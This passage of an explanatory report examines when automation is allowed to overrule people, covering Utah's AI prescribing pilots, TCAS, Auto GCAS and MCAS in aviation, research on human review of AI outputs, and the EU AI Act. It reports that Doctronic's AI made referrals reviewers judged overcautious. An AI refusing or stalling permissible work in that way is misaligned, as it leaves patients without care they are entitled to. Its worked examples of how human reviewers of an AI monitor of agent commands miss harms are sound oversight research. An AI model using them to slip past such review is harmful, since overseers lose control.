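Utah has gone further by letting AI issue prescriptions. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies that want to test a new service, usually in return for safeguards and regular reports. Its first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go through and the next 1,000 afterwards.

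Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, covers new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions, and the AI picks from a fixed set of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued.
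2. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, up to the 500th patient. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser instead describes this stage as covering about 500 further patients.
3. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

At first the doctor reviews the AI's decisions before they take effect, but later checks only a weekly sample of those that already have. If that sample covered one prescription in twenty, the doctor would see about one in twenty of the AI's mistakes.

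The staging mainly tests whether doctors agree with the AI on ordinary cases. Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations before the launch, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce will let Legion, the company running a third pilot, move to monthly samples only after doctors agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

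According to Human Progress's summary of Doctronic's early results, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of those recommendations. Two doctors judging independently would produce that figure if each agreed only about 83% of the time. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review.

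The American College of Physicians objected to the Doctronic pilot partly because, it argued, agreement with reviewers does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use independently. A doctor who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI collected can't notice what it failed to ask, so the doctor and the AI might both approve an acne cream for a patient whose rash isn't acne. A doctor might also approve a plausible recommendation too readily, and that would count as agreement.

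Rare harms are even harder to find. If one Nolla patient in 5,000 received a seriously harmful prescription, there would be only about a one in ten chance of even one such patient appearing in the first two stages. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, enough to include about two such patients, but a reviewer would still have to recognise them. Limiting the AI to mild acne and skin treatments probably protects patients more than the early reviews do, because it reduces the damage a mistake can cause.

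About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. But a doctor was still authorising every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

Doctors have been the most visible opponents. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Nolla consulted the board before launching. Doctors' expertise helps them notice dangers that patients would miss, but they also have a professional interest in who may prescribe.

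The law is unsettled too. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules. Utah has been firmer about responsibility, which mattered so much to the prostate patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that its AI's outputs cause.

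None of the stages tests whether patients in general would accept an unchecked AI. Nolla's patients choose to sign up and pay $4.99 for a subscription, and anyone who dislikes the idea can stay away. Those who join can also reach a human clinician by video or phone at any hour. Utah could learn more by telling new patients plainly whether a doctor will approve their prescription before it is issued, and recording how many then decline. If the state randomly assigned patients to the two arrangements, the difference in refusal rates would show how much a doctor's approval mattered to people seeking a real prescription.

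## When have pilots and passengers let automation overrule people?

Airline pilots must obey a collision-warning system even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Some fighter pilots fly with software that can take over the controls. Passengers are much less willing to fly with no pilot. Regulators have not yet let software replace even one of the two pilots on a large airliner.

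### How TCAS works

Controllers on the ground use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence on board the aircraft if the controllers fail.

1. TCAS sends out radio signals about once a second. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply automatically and give their altitude, and the timing of the replies gives their distance.
2. From the change in distance, TCAS estimates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest. In its simplest form, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. Aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have 36 seconds.
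3. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter*, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The crew looks for the other aircraft and gets ready, but, as *ACAS Bulletin 19* stresses, must keep following the controller's instructions.
4. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

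TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's, but the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, notes that the system works independently of ground equipment and the autopilot, so a breakdown in the control room doesn't disable it. The system sometimes raises unnecessary alerts, and it can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

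### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
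|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
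| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. One of the Tupolev's pilots, who had no official duties on the flight, had pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Nobody had told him that maintenance had disabled a visual alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system but couldn't reach him by phone. He instructed the Tupolev too late to keep the required distance, but BFU found that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

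The Tupolev crew's flight manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international procedures let pilots use their "best judgement" after a TCAS advisory. But ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had said in 1997 training guidance that pilots "should" follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. BFU called the various rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the accident, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS.

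By 2007 the wording was firmer. EUROCONTROL (2007) quotes ICAO's procedures, under which pilots "shall follow the RA" (resolution advisory) even against a controller's instruction. The European version, in CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

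One reason BFU gave for the rule, that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give", would apply to any good monitor. Another reason is more specific to TCAS. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that safety depends on both crews following their instructions, so one crew that makes an exception defeats the other's manoeuvre. Even a pilot with better eyesight or instincts than the software could cause a collision by acting on them. An AI monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands has no second aircraft to coordinate with, so this reason for removing human discretion is weaker there. But Überlingen is still relevant wherever a person and an AI monitor can both give orders, because somebody has to decide beforehand whose orders take priority.

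Pilots have not always followed TCAS when they should have. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a Boeing 767 crew that received a TCAS instruction to descend just after a controller had ordered them to climb. They obeyed the controller and missed another aircraft by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, covers how to use recorded flight data to check whether pilots comply.

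TCAS is the closest precedent for an automated monitor that overrides a human one, but it is better evidence about professionals than about the public. Aviation agencies made the rule that gives TCAS priority, and many passengers have probably never heard of it. They have accepted it only in the sense that they haven't objected.

### Software that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes control of the aircraft to prevent a crash. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to reach the point where it could no longer avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. According to Defence Blog, the system works without any action by the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious, but the pilot can override it.

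The system is designed to keep F-16 pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the software can prevent 98% of these crashes. If the 75% and 98% figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

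The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in ground crashes that November and December. Popular Science describes two later cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which high acceleration made a pilot pass out and the software recovered the jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while *Auto GCAS*, from the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, but these saves are easier to believe than most estimates of prevented harm because an unconscious pilot in a diving jet would almost certainly have died without help. The counts don't include occasions when the software intervened needlessly.

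Fighter pilots had reason to worry about needless interventions because they often fly low on purpose. An unexpected pull-up could spoil an attack or put the jet in an enemy's sights. The designers therefore ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Air Combat Command describes the second requirement as activating only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In AI monitoring terms, the designers prioritized a low false-alarm rate over a high detection rate. This resembles the preference for a slightly less effective vaccine that can't itself cause harm.

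Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied how test pilots came to trust the software. Their trust depended partly on the system not activating unnecessarily and on its recovery manoeuvres resembling a pilot's. Training that demonstrated the system's reliability also helped. In a separate survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations in which they used it.

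Familiarity with how the system behaved probably helped. Fighter pilots also had an unusually strong reason to accept the software, since their own lives depended on it. A developer who installs an AI monitor may instead be protecting other people, who never see it work.

### Would passengers fly without a pilot?

Passengers have little chance to learn how an automated cockpit behaves, and most say they would avoid one. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. About half would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, about eight in ten Americans agreed that two pilots working together in the cockpit are best equipped to handle an emergency. People could agree with that and still board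 a plane with one pilot, and ALPA has an interest in the result.

Neither poll described the automated aircraft as safer. People who refuse to fly without a pilot may just expect more crashes, which is sensible for a technology with no record of carrying airline passengers.

In *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration and Willingness to Fly in Commercial Aviation?*, Rice and Winter (2015) varied who or what would fly an imagined airliner and asked people how they felt and how willing they would be to fly on it. People were less willing when no human pilot was in the cockpit, and fear was among the emotions that statistically accounted for part of the difference. In *What factors predict the type of person who is willing to fly in an autonomous commercial airplane?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2019) found that fear, familiarity with the idea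 and wariness of new technology all helped predict willingness.

These results support the hypothesis about dread and unfamiliarity more directly than most research on AI does. But they can't show that fear causes people's unwillingness to board, because Rice and Winter varied the cockpit and not the fear. A person who believes an aircraft is unsafe will be both frightened and unwilling to board.

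Passengers also have less control in an ordinary aircraft than these answers might suggest, since they can't see the pilots, intervene or choose who flies. Human pilots may reassure them partly because a pilot would be in any crash too, and so has a strong reason to prevent one. Neither an AI monitor nor a human reviewer checking an AI agent's commands from an office shares the risk in this way.

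### Can software replace the second pilot?

The current dispute is over "extended minimum crew operations", a proposal by aircraft manufacturers to have one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would be a more fundamental change than TCAS, which added an automated check to those people were already making. The second pilot is there partly to catch the first one's mistakes, and software would have to take over some of that work.

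The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in flight simulators. They identified several problems:

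- **Cross-checking.** In one simulation, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back. Software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.
- **Incapacity.** A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Sensors aren't yet as reliable, particularly when the incapacity is partial.
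- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, so the sleeping pilot might be of little help at the start of an emergency.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, but the simulated periods alone lasted two and a half hours.

In another simulation, however, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up, although few people took part. The manufacturers also didn't give the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The failure to show that one pilot is as safe as two therefore doesn't prove that one pilot is more dangerous.

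EASA asked those who want to remove the human to prove only that flying would be equally safe, a lower standard than many Americans set for driverless cars. It also wants new cockpit technology to be proven beneficial with two pilots aboard before anyone considers removing one. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency doesn't expect a decision on the rules until the end of the decade. EASA said flights with a single pilot throughout were "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

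Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told ICAO's assembly that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for having only one. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes union leaders who call the idea cost-cutting and predict that passengers "won't accept it". The manufacturers aim to need fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Like the drivers in Minneapolis, the pilots' unions have jobs to protect. But research for the regulator supports the unions' main safety argument, while Waymo's crash record counts against the safety argument the drivers made.

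Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with fewer pilots decades after granting it. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, puts the number of aircraft at about 1,250. The FAA acted because of violations at flight schools and accident figures, according to *FAA verlangt bei etlichen Citation-Modellen wieder zwei Piloten im Cockpit*. The case concerns older jets rather than advanced automation.

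EASA is preparing for more automation alongside the crew. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards AI requirements specific to aviation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018, a false reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

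The pilots in the first crash didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. It became public knowledge in November 2018, the same month that Boeing and the FAA issued bulletins about the problem. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, criticised Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for weak oversight. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

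People could sometimes rescue the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, but they had to diagnose the problem without knowing about the software causing it.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. In November 2020, after changes to the software and pilot training, the FAA let it fly again without requiring Boeing to remove MCAS. The system now compares readings from the two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

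### Why some automation was accepted

The automation that aviation accepted seems to differ from the automation it rejected in having a narrow task, known ways of failing, independent certification, open investigation of accidents, and a crew still on board.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | One pilot in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Avoid other aircraft | Avoid the ground | Adjust the nose | Do much of a second pilot's work |
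| Crew's knowledge of failures | Limits published | Limits tested with pilots | Not told the system existed until after the first crash | Some systems still undisclosed |
| People on board | Full crew | Usual crew | Full crew | One pilot awake |

MCAS shows that a narrow task and a full crew of two pilots aren't enough to make automation safe. It caused two disasters because the approval process failed to correct its design. The first crew didn't know about MCAS, but it had been public knowledge for four months by the second crash, so independent checks of the design look more important than disclosure alone. Auto GCAS complicates the case for independence because the Air Force helped develop the system it then used, although it had a strong interest in keeping its own pilots alive.

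After the Überlingen collision, BFU published the failures of the controllers, crews and regulators, and the remedy gave automation more authority. The open investigations of the 737 MAX crashes led to automation having less. People who see investigators reach both kinds of conclusion have some reason to trust them when they recommend automation.

These are only a few cases, and the five features often occur together, so it is unclear from them how much each one contributes to acceptance. Professionals, not the public, made most of the decisions. An AI monitor for general-purpose agents would have a much broader task than TCAS, and nobody could list every way it might fail in advance. In that respect it is closer to a replacement for the second pilot, and EASA's approach would mean running it alongside human reviewers until its record justified removing them.

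## Does a human in the loop make an automated system safer?

Every kind of automation that aviation has accepted left a crew on board. But a person makes an automated system safer only if they prevent more harm than they cause, and in experiments where people check a machine's output, they often don't. People usually do better with a machine's help than without it. However, when the machine is more accurate than the person, giving the person the final say tends to produce worse results than using the machine alone.

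### Why watching is harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the original argument about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Engineers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. These typically include watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, thought people were badly suited to both jobs. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars also have trouble staying attentive.

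Taking over from the automation is also hard, because operators who seldom control the process lose the skill to do so. They need that skill most in an emergency, when the process is behaving unusually. Bainbridge worried that the first monitors were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Manual operators also used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a monitor who has to act suddenly can't prepare this way.

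Bainbridge's last point applies most directly to AI. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, because nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Careful checking is even harder when there are many items to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reviewers with a daily quota may only be able to keep up by approving most items unread.

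### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

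| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists would have even less reason to be on guard with a more accurate product.

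The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the drop is the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly improved accuracy and wrong advice lowered it below baseline, which suggests that wrong advice is also harmful in itself. Junior staff were more likely to agree with wrong outputs, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to check. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more.

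People also reject correct outputs. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which put more people in jail before trial. Judges may have had reasons that weren't factored into the algorithm, but they also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

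In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital to show why an accurate AI is hard to correct. The hospital's AI is right in 90% of cases and its doctors in 80%. Suppose that each case has only two possible answers, so that overruling a wrong answer always fixes it. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If the doctors overrule 40% of its wrong answers, they fix 40 errors. But if they also overrule 5% of its right answers, they introduce 45, so the hospital ends up with 105 errors instead of the 100 the AI would have made alone.

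More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people overrule its wrong answers at a rate *r*<sub>w</sub> and its right answers at a rate *r*<sub>r</sub>, their involvement raises accuracy only if

*r*<sub>w</sub> / *r*<sub>r</sub> > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If an AI is 90% accurate, people reduce errors only if they overrule its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate they overrule its right ones. At 99% accuracy, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. The formula counts all errors equally, so a doctor who catches a few fatal mistakes could still be worth having.

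### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of these ideas from before generative AI became common. It is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), includes only experiments with generative AI, so the two sets of studies hardly overlap. The effects below are in Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples.

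| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 54 of the update's experiments tested AI alone, so its last figure is based on 171 results. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks that figure to −0.20, but it remains clearly negative.

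In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

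The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner at choosing between fixed options (−0.27), such as whether to flag or pass an action. They did slightly better at creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the combinations studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a human in the loop does.

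These are averages over very different experiments, and they don't show that every human check is harmful. Most of the tasks were fairly ordinary, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters. The update also has no evidence on whether people lose skills over the years. Its results call for some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company audit further samples. They acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors, so the audit may have missed some.

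In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests a better use for people. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, which pointed the same way but were inconclusive. The link could have other causes, since tasks that divide neatly may also be easier. But it could also arise because a person who does a separate job has fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is right.

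### A reviewer who can only dismiss alarms

Suppose an AI monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful cases and 100 harmless ones. A person then reviews all 195 flags and dismisses 60% of the false alarms but only 10% of the true ones.

The review removes 60 false alarms but misses 9.5 harms that the system caught. Since 60 ÷ 9.5 is about 6.3, the review is worthwhile only if a missed harm is less than about 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the expense of paying the reviewer. That might be true of spam, but not of commands that could wipe a customer's database. The company might still think the review was a success, because the share of flags that are correct rises from 49% to 68%. Staff would notice the drop in false alarms at once but might never hear about the additional missed harms.

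This reviewer can't raise the detection rate, because they never see the 9,805 cases that the monitor cleared, five of which are harmful. A second reviewer who searches the cleared cases, with no power to dismiss flags, can raise the detection rate but not lower it. Suppose the second reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful cases they read and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If they read 500 cleared cases at random, they will find a harmful one only about one time in four.

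Many monitors also score each case by how suspicious it looks, and the person can use these scores to choose which cleared cases to check. If four of the five missed cases are among the 500 cleared cases with the highest scores, a person who checks those 500 would find 3.6 of the four on average.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Cases a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 95 | 100 | 0 |
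| Person can dismiss flags | 85.5 | 40 | 195 |
| Person reads 500 random cleared cases | 95.2 | 110 | 500 |
| Person reads the 500 most suspicious cleared cases | 98.6 | 110 | 500 |

The directed search produces fewer than three false alarms for each extra catch, and the random one about 44. But a directed search works only for harms that the monitor rated as somewhat suspicious. If the monitor rates a harmful action as completely innocent, a person will probably find it only by reading at random. Random reading also helps measure how much the monitor misses, though 500 cases are too few for harms this rare. Even if a perfect reader found no harm in those 500, more than 50 of the 9,805 cases could still be harmful, at the 95% confidence level.

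The person reading at random would also see only about one harmful case in 2,000, and Bainbridge thought people couldn't keep watching closely when so little happens. The assumed 90% is therefore optimistic. In the directed search, about one case in 125 is harmful, so the reader has a little more to find.

A company that needs to reduce false alarms could require two reviewers to agree before dismissing a flag. If they made mistakes independently, they would wrongly dismiss only 1% of the true alarms and still remove 36% of the false ones. The review would then be worthwhile unless a missed harm was more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. But two people who see the same misleading evidence will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

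### Rules that reassure without protecting

Green's main concern is that a human check can make a bad system acceptable without making it better. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found little evidence that people could do the checking these policies relied on. He concluded that the policies gave governments and the public a false sense of security, and let officials adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected.

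Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about a risk score used in sentencing. Wisconsin's supreme court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it because judges could use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because it concluded that the judge would have given the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it needs to be accurate, even when judges have discretion.

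A company or agency can also gain legally from adding a person who does very little. The EU's data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, so with even a token reviewer, those rights might not apply. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title, a term modelled on greenwashing, to mean advertising a human in the loop without evidence that the person has any effect.

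In-Mind describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the AI's errors. Part of the appeal may be familiarity, since even a human with a purely symbolic role can make an AI decision feel more like an ordinary one. That would support the idea that people resist automated oversight because it is unfamiliar. But people also assume that a human can catch mistakes, explain a decision or be persuaded to change it.

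Green's evidence comes mainly from tools that score or identify people, many of them inaccurate. It shows that people are poor at correcting a bad algorithm's mistakes, but not that the algorithm would do less harm without human oversight. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed human check works before they rely on it, but he doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

### Can better working conditions help?

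Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight fails easily, but blame much of the failure on how organisations set it up. They argue that overseers need training, clear responsibilities, enough time and software that shows them the information they need. They also distinguish correcting single outputs in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report, from watching a system's results over days or weeks, as when a developer notices that the AI has become less accurate since last month. Looking for trends doesn't require anyone to stay constantly alert, so it avoids part of Bainbridge's problem.

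Some of these failures have specific remedies. People make better use of an algorithm if they must commit to a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion, which should weaken automation bias. Bainbridge recommended that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses instead of checking everything.

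Recent medical research gives some support for training doctors to use AI. In one randomised study, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, though the model did well alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI or when it is built into how they work together. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood disorders but did not help specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

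Green leaves open whether training and design could improve human oversight, but doubts that they can solve the whole problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and it can't give people better judgement than a machine that outperforms them. It is also expensive, which gives a company that automates to save on staff a reason to skip it. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice at dealing with faults.

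### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with some of these failures. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The European Commission's text qualifies these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that organisations using these systems are also expected under the Act to give overseers training, authority and support.

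Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block a match, whereas in the earlier example both reviewers had to agree to dismiss an alarm. If reviewers had the same error rates as in that example and made mistakes independently, requiring two confirmations would remove 84% of the false matches but also 19% of the true ones. That trade-off makes sense where a false match could put an innocent person in jail. However, EU or national law can waive the rule if it considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

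None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

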